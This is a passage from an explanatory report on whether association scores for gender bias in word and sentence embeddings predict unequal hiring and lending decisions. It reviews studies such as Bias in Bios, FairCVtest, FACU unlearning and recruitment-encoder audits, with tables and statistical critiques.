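Vector length often affected the scores, but not in a consistent direction. In word2vec, longer vectors tended to have lower scores on all three tests. In fastText, the science score tended to rise with length while the other two fell. Rai and Awekar also compared BERT and ELMo models of different sizes, but these ready-made models differed in more than vector length.

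The difference between the columns is more striking than the effect of length. From the same text, word2vec learned strong stereotypical associations, while fastText's average scores leaned in the anti-stereotypical direction. Either the training method determines much of the bias, or WEAT responds to features of the vectors that have little to do with gender. Rai and Awekar trained only one model of each length and measured no decisions, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

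Beattie, Corpus and colleagues (2023) came closer to a controlled comparison in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*. They trained a Spotify podcast recommendation model twice, changing only whether users' gender was an input. The model learns a vector for each user and each podcast from listening records. A linear classifier could predict gender from a user's vector with 99.3% accuracy when gender was an input, and still with about 83% accuracy when it was not.

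The podcast vectors changed much less. When the researchers averaged the vectors of three podcasts from each user's history, they predicted the user's gender with 83.2% accuracy if the model had received gender and 82.9% if it hadn't. The listening records alone were enough to make gender predictable from the podcast vectors. Since removing the gender column greatly affected one set of vectors but had almost no effect on another from the same model, an auditor should test whichever vectors the next system will use.

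Beattie and colleagues also adapted WEAT to test whether sports podcasts were closer to male users and true crime podcasts to female ones. Without gender as an input, the total association score fell by 21%, from 612 to 481, but the effect size fell only from 1.81 to 1.78. The spread of the individual scores evidently shrank by almost the same proportion as the total, so the effect size alone would have hidden most of the change.

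These figures don't show that the recommendations were unfair. Men and women listen to different podcasts on average, and the researchers note that some people would consider recommendations based on those habits useful. The researchers didn't measure how removing gender changed the final lists of recommendations.

### The recruitment-embedding audit

Yadav's 2026 audit is more relevant to hiring because it compares the kind of encoders that match candidates with jobs. Its cleanest comparison is between versions of one model, E5-Base. One version had extra training to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant to each other. Another was trained to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, a method called knowledge distillation. All the versions encoded the same 99,000 biographies. Yadav counts lower similarity between women's and men's biographies as more bias.

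Yadav's first test was invalid because it treated pairs of biographies as independent, which made even a trivial difference look significant. The corrected version is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in the 28 occupations' scores by size and checks whether increases or decreases dominate.

| Version | Mean similarity | Change from E5-Base | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
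| E5-Base | 0.776 | | | |
| Binary classification | 0.764 | −0.012 | −0.028 to 0.002 | 0.218 |
| Distillation | 0.599 | −0.177 | −0.187 to −0.167 | 0.000000007 |

The last p-value is the lowest the test can give for 28 occupations, which means similarity fell in every one. Yadav concludes that distillation significantly increases measured bias, whereas the evidence doesn't show that binary classification changes it. The audit also covers two versions of the larger E5 model, but it compares them with E5-Base, so those comparisons mix the effects of size and fine-tuning.

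The corrected test shows that similarity fell, but not that gender was the reason, because the score also falls when an encoder spreads all the biographies further apart, regardless of gender.

To check for the effect of anisotropy, Yadav tried to reduce it by subtracting the average vector from every embedding (mean-centering) and by removing the directions in which the vectors varied most. After these changes, the difference between the distilled model and E5-Base was unstable and sometimes reversed. Yadav therefore no longer treats the fall from 0.776 to 0.599 as conclusive on its own, although the paper's abstract still presents it as a significant increase in bias.

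The training method may explain the drop. The distilled model's teacher was E5-Base, so a perfect copy would have kept the score of 0.776. But Yadav gives MarginMSE as an example of the training objective, which teaches a model to match the differences between the teacher's similarity scores instead of the scores themselves. If the distilled model learned this way, its similarities could all have fallen together without any change in how it treats gender. The paper doesn't specify which texts the two versions learned from, so the training data may also have contributed.

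Yadav cites the StereoSet results as support. On stereotypes about professions, the distilled model's bias toward stereotypical completions was 0.0129 (p = 0.0004), compared with 0.0018 for E5-Base. That result would remain significant after correcting for the audit's 24 StereoSet tests, but the test compares the distilled model with zero, not with E5-Base. Many stereotypes about professions also have nothing to do with gender. In the gender category, the distilled model's score of 0.0132 was significant, while the binary version's slightly higher score of 0.0142 was not. These figures are poor evidence that distillation increases gender bias and binary classification doesn't.

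The audit didn't use any of the embeddings to rank candidates, so it is still unknown whether distillation would change which candidates a recruiter sees. A firm could test this by using each version to rank the same applicants for the same job descriptions, then comparing the women's share of the top 20.

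## Whether association scores predict unequal decisions

Like Yadav, researchers often measure only association scores, because these require just word lists or sample texts, while a decision test requires labelled records and a trained classifier. Association scores can replace decision tests only if they predict unequal decisions. To check this, researchers make many versions of a representation with different association scores, train a model for the same task on each version, and correlate the scores with the gender gaps in the models' results.

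### What a weak correlation can mean

Suppose that raising an association score by 0.1 always widens a firm's parity gap by 1 point, and that chance in training adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores of the versions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the gaps they cause have one of 5 points, and the correlation is

5 / √(5² + 3²) = 0.86

If the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the correlation is 1/√(1² + 3²) = 0.32. The score affects decisions equally in both cases, but the correlation is weaker in the second set of versions because their scores vary less.

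Noise in the score also weakens the correlation. If half of the variation in the measured scores came from an arbitrary choice of words, the correlation of 0.86 would fall to 0.86 × √0.5 = 0.61. Some bias scores depend heavily on wording. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured which pronouns six open language models preferred for people with attributes such as long hair or a moustache. In most of the models, mentioning gender in the prompt or phrasing the prompt as an instruction moved roughly half of the probability from one pronoun to another. These scores came from word probabilities, not vectors, but testing a sentence encoder requires similar choices of wording.

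A weak correlation may also mean that the two metrics measure different biases. A score for how strongly an embedding associates women with the arts may have little to do with whether a system recognises female surgeons. If two ways of altering the embedding have opposite effects, pooling their results can hide both effects. Concluding that no link exists requires a fairly careful experiment that rules out all these explanations.

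### Early tests on word embeddings

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran the first systematic test in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and used two methods to raise and lower their WEAT scores. One method removed sentences from the training text, either ones like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken a stereotype or ones that contradicted the stereotype to strengthen it. The other moved the trained vectors closer together or further apart.

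The researchers froze each version and used it in two kinds of system. One identified whom a pronoun refers to. They tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences about workers in which the pronoun either fits or contradicts the occupation's stereotype. The other detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They measured gaps in recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

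Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship between WEAT and the gaps held for every task and embedding. On WinoBias, WEAT correlated moderately and positively with the gaps for word2vec, but there was no significant correlation for fastText. In Spanish hate speech, no condition showed a positive correlation for gender. In English hate speech, the recall gap rose with WEAT when the researchers had altered the finished vectors but fell with it when they had altered the training text, so the pooled results showed no correlation. The researchers advised against using WEAT to measure progress in removing bias.

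In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two metrics had mostly measured different biases. The WEAT lists contrasted career with family, and maths or science with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about specific occupations. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the embeddings, using both the original lists and new lists drawn from each task. The table shows the range of correlations for gender across both types of embedding and several measures of the gap.

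| Word lists | WinoBias | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Lists drawn from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

The change on WinoBias is large, but Katô and Miyao used the new lists both to alter the embeddings and to score them. With the original lists, they had mainly altered the embeddings of words about careers, science and the arts, so the associations that matter for WinoBias may hardly have varied. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better measurement and how much from altering more relevant words.

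WinoBias unsurprisingly gave the strongest result, since the system has to connect an occupation with "he" or "she", which is almost what WEAT measures. A hate-speech detector classifies a whole tweet, and a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. A classifier that processes whole résumés is probably more like the detector than the WinoBias system.

Even on WinoBias, a gap of about 0.1 in F1, which combines precision and recall, remained when the WEAT score was zero. A high correlation shows that the score ranks versions well, but it does not show that a score of zero means no gap.

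### Gender extractability and retrained classifiers

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) reversed the experiment. It reduced bias in the task's training data, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the result, and checked whether the model's vectors had changed. The two intrinsic metrics were CEAT, a version of WEAT for models whose word vectors depend on context, and compression, which comes from Voita and Titov's description-length probe and is higher when gender is easier to extract.

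One task was to predict people's occupations from online biographies. For each occupation, the researchers subtracted one gender's true positive rate from the other's, then correlated these gaps with women's share of the occupation. A high correlation means the model's errors follow the stereotype. They calculated the correlation for the fine-tuned model, then again after freezing the encoder and retraining only the classification layer on the original biographies.

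| Change to the training data | Compression | CEAT | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Duplicating examples to balance the genders | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Removing examples to balance the genders | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Deleting names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples cut the correlation the most, from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression hardly fell, and most of the pattern returned with the new classification layer. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. When they trained a classifier on the balanced biographies without changing RoBERTa, the correlation was 0.15. The improvement can therefore come entirely from the classifier, in which case a firm that reuses the encoder and trains its own classifier will not get it.

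In the occupation task, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the total true positive rate gap before retraining, but 45% afterwards. CEAT accounted for 2% before and 4% afterwards. In the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the WinoBias gap before retraining and 71% afterwards, while CEAT accounted for 25% before and less than 1% afterwards.

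These figures may overstate how dependable compression is. The pronoun task had only four kinds of training data. Two included gender-swapped copies of the text and gave low compression and small gaps, while the other two gave higher compression and large gaps. Repeating each with ten random seeds adds points, but they still form essentially two clusters. The probe in that task predicted the stereotyped gender of an occupation rather than the gender of a person, so it measured something close to an association.

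### Why the two can vary independently

Cabello and colleagues draw a general condition, the In-Group Affinity Assumption, from their thought experiment about the word "northern". Under this assumption, correcting the words that describe a group improves a system's performance for the group's members only if they use those words more often than other people do, or use them differently.

There is evidence that people often write more about other groups than about their own. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars are among the best signs that a user is a young woman. Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican Party more than Republicans do. The main exception discussed is slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed.

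Résumés may be another exception. Women are more likely than men to list a women's chess club or college, so an encoder's associations with "women's" would affect mostly women. Association and unequal treatment need not occur together, but how closely they are linked in a particular system depends on what applicants write.

Cabello and colleagues also compared 13 language models. They measured association in three ways, using "he", "she" and 60 occupations. They measured fairness by testing how well each model predicted the words that women and men had chosen to complete sentences. WinoBias instead uses sentences about women and men, regardless of who wrote them. The small version of RoBERTa had one of the larger scores on one association measure, yet it predicted women's and men's words almost equally well.

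The paper reports only whether each correlation was positive or negative, and concludes that association and fairness are uncorrelated. The published scores partly support this. Five of the six possible correlations between the size of the association and the performance gap are between about −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth is about 0.6, which means models with stronger associations tended to have larger gaps. With 13 models, one such result among six could easily be chance, but a sample this small could also miss a moderate link. The thought experiment supports independence better than these correlations do.

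### Newer models and more realistic tests

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent language models for bias by social class instead of gender. It used Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the elite. In the association test, each model was given only a surname and divided 100 points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In the decision test, each model scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the name changed between versions of a profile.

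Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones, and the difference was significant in seven of the eight models. Rare surnames without elite connotations did not have the same effect, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference. The models' decisions hardly changed with the surname. In five models, the study ruled out an average effect of more than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its decision scores for elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points on average.

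Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation alone is weak evidence either way. The decision effects were also so small that there was almost no variation to predict, which is the narrow-range problem again. Gemini's result is more informative than the correlation because it combined a strong association with equal treatment, which shows that a strong association doesn't guarantee unequal decisions.

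The profiles gave the models clear evidence about each candidate, which may have limited the influence of surnames. Removing the explicit scoring weights did not give elite surnames a reliable advantage either, but the study didn't test vague or incomplete records. The models also received the names directly in prompts, whereas a classifier trained on a firm's past decisions could learn to use an association that these models did not use.

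*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard test with more realistic uses of nine language models. The standard test gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female next words. For the realistic tests, the models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners, each about a worker in one of 40 occupations. The researchers scored every test for three kinds of bias: how far the model was from an even gender split, which gender it favoured overall, and how closely it followed occupational stereotypes.

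The standard scores had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. The standard test was no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in realistic use. The realistic tests mostly didn't predict one another either, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write unbalanced user profiles. None of these tasks involves selecting people, and nine models is another small sample. But if results don't carry over from stories to user profiles, an employer shouldn't assume that a vendor's test on one kind of job applies to another.

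### Changing the association and measuring the decisions

Comparisons between finished models are also weak because the models differ in much more than their associations. Altering the association within one model keeps those other differences fixed, so any change in its decisions must come from the alteration or from chance. In an early example, van der Wal and colleagues found that changing the gender bias in their LSTM's input embeddings also changed the bias in its later behaviour.

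Arzaghi and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for hiring and credit. They used three language models: Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion and Gemma-2 with 2 billion. Their method, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU), trains a model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. It minimises

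L = −λ₁ L_unlearn + λ₂ L_learn + λ₃ L_gap + λ₄ L_norm

The first term makes the stereotypical answer less likely, and the second makes the other answer more likely. L_gap is the squared difference between the two probabilities, so it pushes them towards equality. L_norm penalises changes in the model's responses to neutral prompts. The λs set the weight of each term.

Training without the third term, L_gap, could overshoot. Gemma originally assigned the stereotypical answer 81% of the probability shared between the two answers. Ordinary unlearning, which omits L_gap, reduced this share to zero, while FACU reduced it to 45%.

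The researchers measured the average difference between the two answers' probabilities on three sets of questions. SocioEconomicQA is about money and work, and FACU trained on other questions from the same set. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover a wider range of stereotypes.

| Model | SocioEconomicQA | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.360 → 0.225 | 0.616 → 0.427 |
| Gemma | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.621 → 0.328 | 0.654 → 0.488 |
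| Phi | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.519 → 0.469 | 0.631 → 0.600 |

FACU therefore removed 85% to 93% of the difference on questions like those it trained on, but much less elsewhere, especially in Phi.

The researchers then tested the original and altered models on three tables of records: German Credit, ACS Employment and Adult. In German Credit, the task is to classify 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. In ACS Employment, it is to predict which of 22,835 people from Utah are employed. The researchers converted each record to text, then either trained a logistic regression on the frozen model's embeddings or fine-tuned the model itself to give the answer. The table shows the demographic parity gap (DP) and the equalized odds gap (EO) before and after FACU. Neither gap shows the direction of the difference, and EO here is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

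| Dataset and model | DP, embeddings | EO, embeddings | DP, fine-tuned | EO, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, Llama | 0.084 → 0.071 | 0.268 → 0.258 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.275 → 0.265 |
| ACS, Gemma | 0.071 → 0.054 | 0.264 → 0.248 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.258 → 0.244 |
| ACS, Phi | 0.075 → 0.063 | 0.287 → 0.261 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.318 → 0.288 |
| Adult, Llama | 0.302 → 0.299 | 0.312 → 0.291 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
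| Adult, Gemma | 0.303 → 0.301 | 0.291 → 0.288 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Adult, Phi | 0.303 → 0.302 | 0.292 → 0.287 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |
| German, Llama | 0.079 → 0.073 | 0.171 → 0.152 | 0.050 → 0.118 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| German, Gemma | 0.063 → 0.067 | 0.094 → 0.141 | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| German, Phi | 0.038 → 0.024 | 0.097 → 0.082 | 0.138 → 0.070 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

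Of the 36 gaps, 32 shrank. The four that grew were all on German Credit, both gaps for Gemma's embeddings and both for the fine-tuned Llama, whose parity gap more than doubled. The largest reductions were also on German Credit, for the fine-tuned Phi. Such large changes in both directions suggest that results on this small dataset are noisy. The fine-tuned models were also much less accurate on German Credit, at 64% to 68%, than the classifiers trained on embeddings, at 80% to 82%.

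Most improvements were small. The parity gap fell by an average of 0.007 with embeddings and 0.008 with fine-tuned models. On Adult, it never fell by more than 0.011 from a starting point of at least 0.30, so removing most of the measured association left nearly all of the inequality in predictions. The census records in Adult contain income differences by gender that don't depend on a language model's associations.

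Arzaghi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.019 for each of the two metrics, which matches a one-sided sign test with eight improvements in nine fine-tuned settings. The test uses only the direction of each change, so a fall of 0.002 counts as much as a rise of 0.068. It also treats the nine settings as independent, although they share three models and three datasets. Accuracy did not change significantly. The evidence for a small average benefit is stronger than the evidence for a benefit in any particular system.

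A larger fall in association did not always bring a larger fall in unfairness. Phi had the smallest absolute reduction in association on all three sets of questions, yet it was the only model whose gaps shrank in every setting. The researchers say they haven't established a direct or monotonic relationship between the two.

FACU may also have changed more than the association. It updated all of a model's parameters using questions about money, including some about income and employment that the researchers added to match the later tasks. This training could have altered how the models represent jobs or income, apart from any link with gender. A useful control would be to train models on similar questions that don't mention gender. Another would be to run the same decision tests on the overcorrected models. If the association causes the gap, reversing it should move the gap further than balancing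 it does.

Combining FACU with a change to the task data sometimes had a much larger effect than either alone. The researchers added a copy of each training record with the person's gender switched and the outcome unchanged. For embeddings on ACS Employment, the added copies alone left parity gaps of 0.061 to 0.080, and FACU alone left gaps of 0.054 to 0.071. Together they reduced the gaps to between 0.014 and 0.016. But on German Credit, the combination raised Gemma's parity gap from 0.063 to 0.085.

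### When a score is a useful warning

An association score matters most when the system uses the association directly. Suppose a recruiter ranks résumés by their cosine similarity to a job description, without a trained classifier. If adding "women's" to the name of a chess club lowers a résumé's similarity by 0.02, a candidate whose résumé includes the word can fall below the next candidate when less than 0.02 separates them. The association score then measures part of the decision rule, if it uses the same vectors as the ranking and the kinds of words that applicants write.

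Scores are also useful for comparing versions of one encoder. A sudden rise after an update is a good reason to repeat the decision test before using the new version. A high result from a gender probe is also a good reason to repeat the test if someone has reduced the gap by changing only the classifier, because the next firm to train a classifier on that encoder may bring the gap back. A company that publishes an encoder for others to use may have only these warnings as evidence.

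No published result justifies approving an encoder for hiring or lending because its association score is low, or rejecting one only because its score is high. A firm also can't use the score to work out how many women it will turn down. It could try to calibrate the score by testing several versions of an encoder on its own records, fitting a line that predicts the parity gap from the score, and checking the line's predictions on further versions. Every version used to fit or check the line needs its own decision test, so calibration would save work only if the firm expected to compare many more versions on the same task.

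## Applying the measurements to hiring

Employers usually rank the applicants for a vacancy and interview those at the top, so each person's chances depend on who else applied. Applicants' records are mostly free text, in which almost any detail can act as a proxy for gender, such as a women's college, parental leave, a sport or a habit of phrasing.

The labels in past hiring data are also a problem. They show which applicants managers chose and how they rated them, but not how the rejected applicants would have done the job. An auditor who tests a new system against these labels is mostly testing whether the system agrees with the managers.

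### Parity and recall on a shortlist

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the payroll firm, which ranks them by score and interviews the top 20, seven of whom are women. The selection rates are 7% for women and 13% for men, so the parity gap is −6 points and the ratio of selection rates is 0.54. The gap looks small only because so few applicants get an interview. Even if all 20 were men, the gap would be just −20 points, so the ratio is more informative for short lists.

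Some studies divide the number of women on the list by the number of men. This equals the ratio of selection rates only when equal numbers of women and men applied. If 50 women and 150 men applied and the list had 5 women and 15 men, the ratio of women to men on the list would be 0.33, even though the firm selected 10% of each group.

To measure a recall gap, the auditor compares the firm's list with a reference ranking they trust, such as one based on outside assessors' ratings. Suppose the assessors' top 20 has ten women and ten men, and the firm's list includes six of those women and nine of those men. Recall is 0.60 for women and 0.90 for men, a gap of −0.30. This is the equal opportunity gap, with a place in the assessors' top 20 as the positive outcome. A reference ranking based on the managers' ratings could hide the gap, because it would leave out women the managers had underrated.

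The result also depends on where the list ends:

| Length of list | Women | Men | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 19 | 21 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The auditor should therefore find out how far down the list recruiters read, and report the ratio at that length and a few others. A single short list is weak evidence. A firm that filled a 20-person short list without regard to gender would include seven or fewer women about one time in eight, so an auditor needs the lists for many similar vacancies.

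Shortlists can also change because applicants use AI. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) took real résumés and job postings from before ChatGPT and had three language models rewrite each résumé to suit its posting. When résumés were ranked by similarity to the posting, one rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences had no support in the original résumé. Removing or replacing those sentences removed nearly all the apparent improvement in match, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. The study isn't about gender, but it suggests that an audit of last year's résumés may not reliably predict this year's shortlists.

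### Occupations predicted from biographies

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), an early large study of gender bias in recruitment data, examined occupation prediction, a simpler task than ranking. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest, as a recruiter's search tool might. Steed and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues later used the same biographies in their experiments.

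The researchers compared three representations of the biographies. The first, a bag of words, has one column for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the biography contains it. The second is the average of the biography's fastText word vectors, and the third comes from a recurrent neural network trained on the task. The researchers measured the gap in true positive rates for each occupation and correlated it with women's share of the occupation, as Orgad and colleagues later did. They did this both with and without explicit gender words such as first names, "she" and "Mr".

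| Representation | Correlation with gender words | Correlation without them | Predictions changed by swapping gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The positive correlations mean that the classifiers tended to miss people whose gender was in the minority in their occupation. For example, women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the bag-of-words classifier recognised, because it recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. In a simulation where the people recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, the minority gender's share kept shrinking.

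A classifier can behave this way without a stereotyped encoder. If a biography could describe either a surgeon or a physician, and a larger share of physicians are women, then "she" is evidence for "physician". A classifier trained only for accuracy uses that evidence and misclassifies some female surgeons as physicians. The bag of words has no pretrained associations, yet its gaps followed the occupations' gender mix as closely as the others did.

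The first two rows of the table use the same type of classifier, so they come close to a controlled comparison of raw text with an embedding. Swapping the gender words changed more than twice as many predictions with the word vectors as with the bag of words. The embedding introduced bias by that measure but almost none by the correlations, which don't measure the size of the gaps.

Deleting the explicit gender words narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly the same, but it didn't hide gender completely. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained gender classifiers on a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation couldn't be used to predict gender. The classifiers were right 65.5% of the time with the bag of words and 68.2% with the recurrent network, so most of the recoverable gender information was available from the words alone. The most revealing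 words included "women", "husband" and "mother".

### Applicants with a known label bias

The biographies have no ratings, so they can't show what happens when managers underrate women. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, built a test for this called FairCVtest. It contains 24,000 synthetic applicants, each with 12 features for qualifications such as education, experience and languages. The unbiased score is

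T = β + Σ αᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is a qualification, αᵢ is a weight chosen with advice from a recruitment expert, and β is a little random noise. A second, gender-biased score applies a penalty that makes women score lower than men with the same qualifications. The inherited label bias is therefore known exactly, which it almost never is in an employer's records.

Peña and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the scores, then took the 100 highest-ranked of 4,800 test applicants. The list was about half women unless the system had both biased scores and a cue to gender:

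| Scores used for training | Inputs besides qualifications | Men in top 100 | Women in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Gender | 51 | 49 |
| Biased | Gender | 87 | 13 |
| Biased | None | 50 | 50 |
| Biased | Embedding of a face photograph | 77 | 23 |
| Biased | Face embedding with gender information removed | 50 | 50 |

Although the face encoder was trained to recognise individuals rather than detect gender, adding its embedding to the qualifications cut the number of women from 50 to 23. With the qualifications as the baseline and the biased scores held fixed, the introduced bias is 27 places in 100.

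This is an extreme case of the interaction between labels and representation. Biased labels didn't harm the list when the system had no cue to gender, and the gender column caused almost no harm when the labels were unbiased. Peña and colleagues didn't test the face embedding with unbiased scores, but it would probably have made little difference, because it is a less clear cue than the gender column.

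Real résumés would rarely give such a clean result, because experience and career breaks usually differ between women and men. The synthetic qualifications are unrelated to gender by design, so a system that uses only qualifications has no proxy from which to learn the penalty.

### Nine encoders on the same data

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used a version of these data that includes short biographies. Their study produced rankings, unlike Yadav's audit of recruitment embeddings. They encoded the biographies with nine pretrained models, combined each embedding with the applicant's qualifications, and trained a network to predict the gender-biased scores. They repeated this with scrubbed biographies, which had names, pronouns and titles removed.

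A separate network predicted gender from the same inputs. Women and men were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers took the top 100 of 4,800 test applicants and divided the number from the less common gender in that group by the number from the other, so a ratio of 1 means an even split. They measured the recall gap against the top 100 applicants by unbiased score, which the hiring network never saw in training.

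| Encoder | Gender accuracy, original (%) | Parity ratio, original | Recall gap, original | Gender accuracy, scrubbed (%) | Parity ratio, scrubbed | Recall gap, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 98.5 | 0.266 | 0.568 | 74.5 | 0.724 | 0.190 |
| GloVe | 97.6 | 0.235 | 0.627 | 75.7 | 0.754 | 0.208 |
| BERT | 99.0 | 0.266 | 0.526 | 77.4 | 0.724 | 0.150 |
| RoBERTa | 96.9 | 0.299 | 0.545 | 76.8 | 0.724 | 0.129 |
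| MPNet | 99.3 | 0.250 | 0.545 | 77.0 | 0.695 | 0.150 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97.7 | 0.299 | 0.486 | 75.4 | 0.724 | 0.129 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 98.4 | 0.316 | 0.526 | 74.9 | 0.667 | 0.209 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5 | 0.333 | 0.488 | 80.2 | 0.852 | 0.151 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 99.2 | 0.282 | 0.527 | 76.6 | 0.923 | 0.089 |

Scrubbing helped with every encoder. On the original biographies, the most balanced list was split 75–25 and the least balanced 81–19. After scrubbing, the splits ranged from 60–40 to 52–48. Recall was lower for women than for men in every case, but the gap was much smaller after scrubbing.

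After scrubbing, text-embedding-3-large had the highest gender accuracy and the second-best parity ratio. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produced the least fair list by parity ratio and had the second-lowest gender accuracy. Across the nine encoders, gender accuracy after scrubbing correlated at about 0.5 with the parity ratio and −0.4 with the recall gap, so encoders that revealed more gender tended, if anything, to produce fairer lists. Correlations of that size could easily be chance with nine encoders, and the correlation with the parity ratio falls to about 0.2 without text-embedding-3-large.

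The researchers also computed the KL divergence between women's and men's predicted scores, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. This metric gives the opposite impression, because after scrubbing it was highest for text-embedding-3-large, at 0.031. KL divergence covers all 4,800 applicants, while the parity ratio covers only the top 100, so an encoder can do badly on one and well on the other.

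Many of the differences between encoders amount to one or two people. The recall figures fit a reference list of 51 women and 49 men, so finding one more woman raises women's recall by 2 points. A 42–58 split between the genders gives a ratio of 0.724, and swapping one person makes it 43–57, a ratio of 0.754. Even if gender had no effect on the ranking, the number of women in the top 100 would typically vary by about five between applicant pools.

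The networks also differed in more than their encoders. For each encoder, the researchers chose the network's settings by minimising

prediction error + α × KL divergence

They tried several values of α and chose one for each encoder. On scrubbed text, these values ranged from 0.1 to 2, so some systems were pushed harder towards fairness than others. Average prediction error, measured against the biased scores, was 0.082 and 0.087 for the two OpenAI encoders and 0.050 to 0.058 for the rest. The OpenAI encoders' better parity may therefore be due to their networks learning the biased scores less well, rather than to a property of the embeddings.

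The study has no system that uses qualifications alone. The 2020 results suggest that such a system would have produced a roughly even list, in which case the remaining imbalance comes from the biographies. The study can't show whether an encoder made the imbalance worse than the words themselves would have, because it has no bag-of-words system, or how much depends on pretraining, because it has no randomly initialised encoder. Training wasn't repeated with different seeds, so chance could account for much of the ranking. The gender classifier also received the qualifications, but this probably matters little because they are unrelated to gender by design.

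The results therefore support scrubbing, and they show that choosing an encoder by its gender probe can fail. Although text-embedding-3-small came closest to parity, that result doesn't justify choosing it.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns to make gender harder to predict, as FairTFM does. These are averages over the nine encoders:

| Biographies | Training | Parity ratio | Recall gap | Average recall |
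|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Original | Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Scrubbed | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Scrubbed | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

On the original biographies, adversarial training narrowed the recall gap for all nine encoders, though scrubbing worked better. On scrubbed biographies, it narrowed the gap for five encoders and widened it for four. The ratio for text-embedding-3-small fell from 0.923 to 0.667, a difference of eight people. The researchers conclude that adversarial training can complement scrubbing but not replace it. On average, combining them improved parity very little, but the combined systems found more of the best-qualified applicants.

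### Opposite gaps in different occupations

A single average can hide gender gaps when an employer recruits for several occupations. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to be electricians, and a system invites 30 of the women and 35 of the men. Another 100 women and 100 men apply to be nurses, and it invites 35 of the women and 30 of the men. Overall, it invites 65 women and 65 men, so the parity gap is zero.

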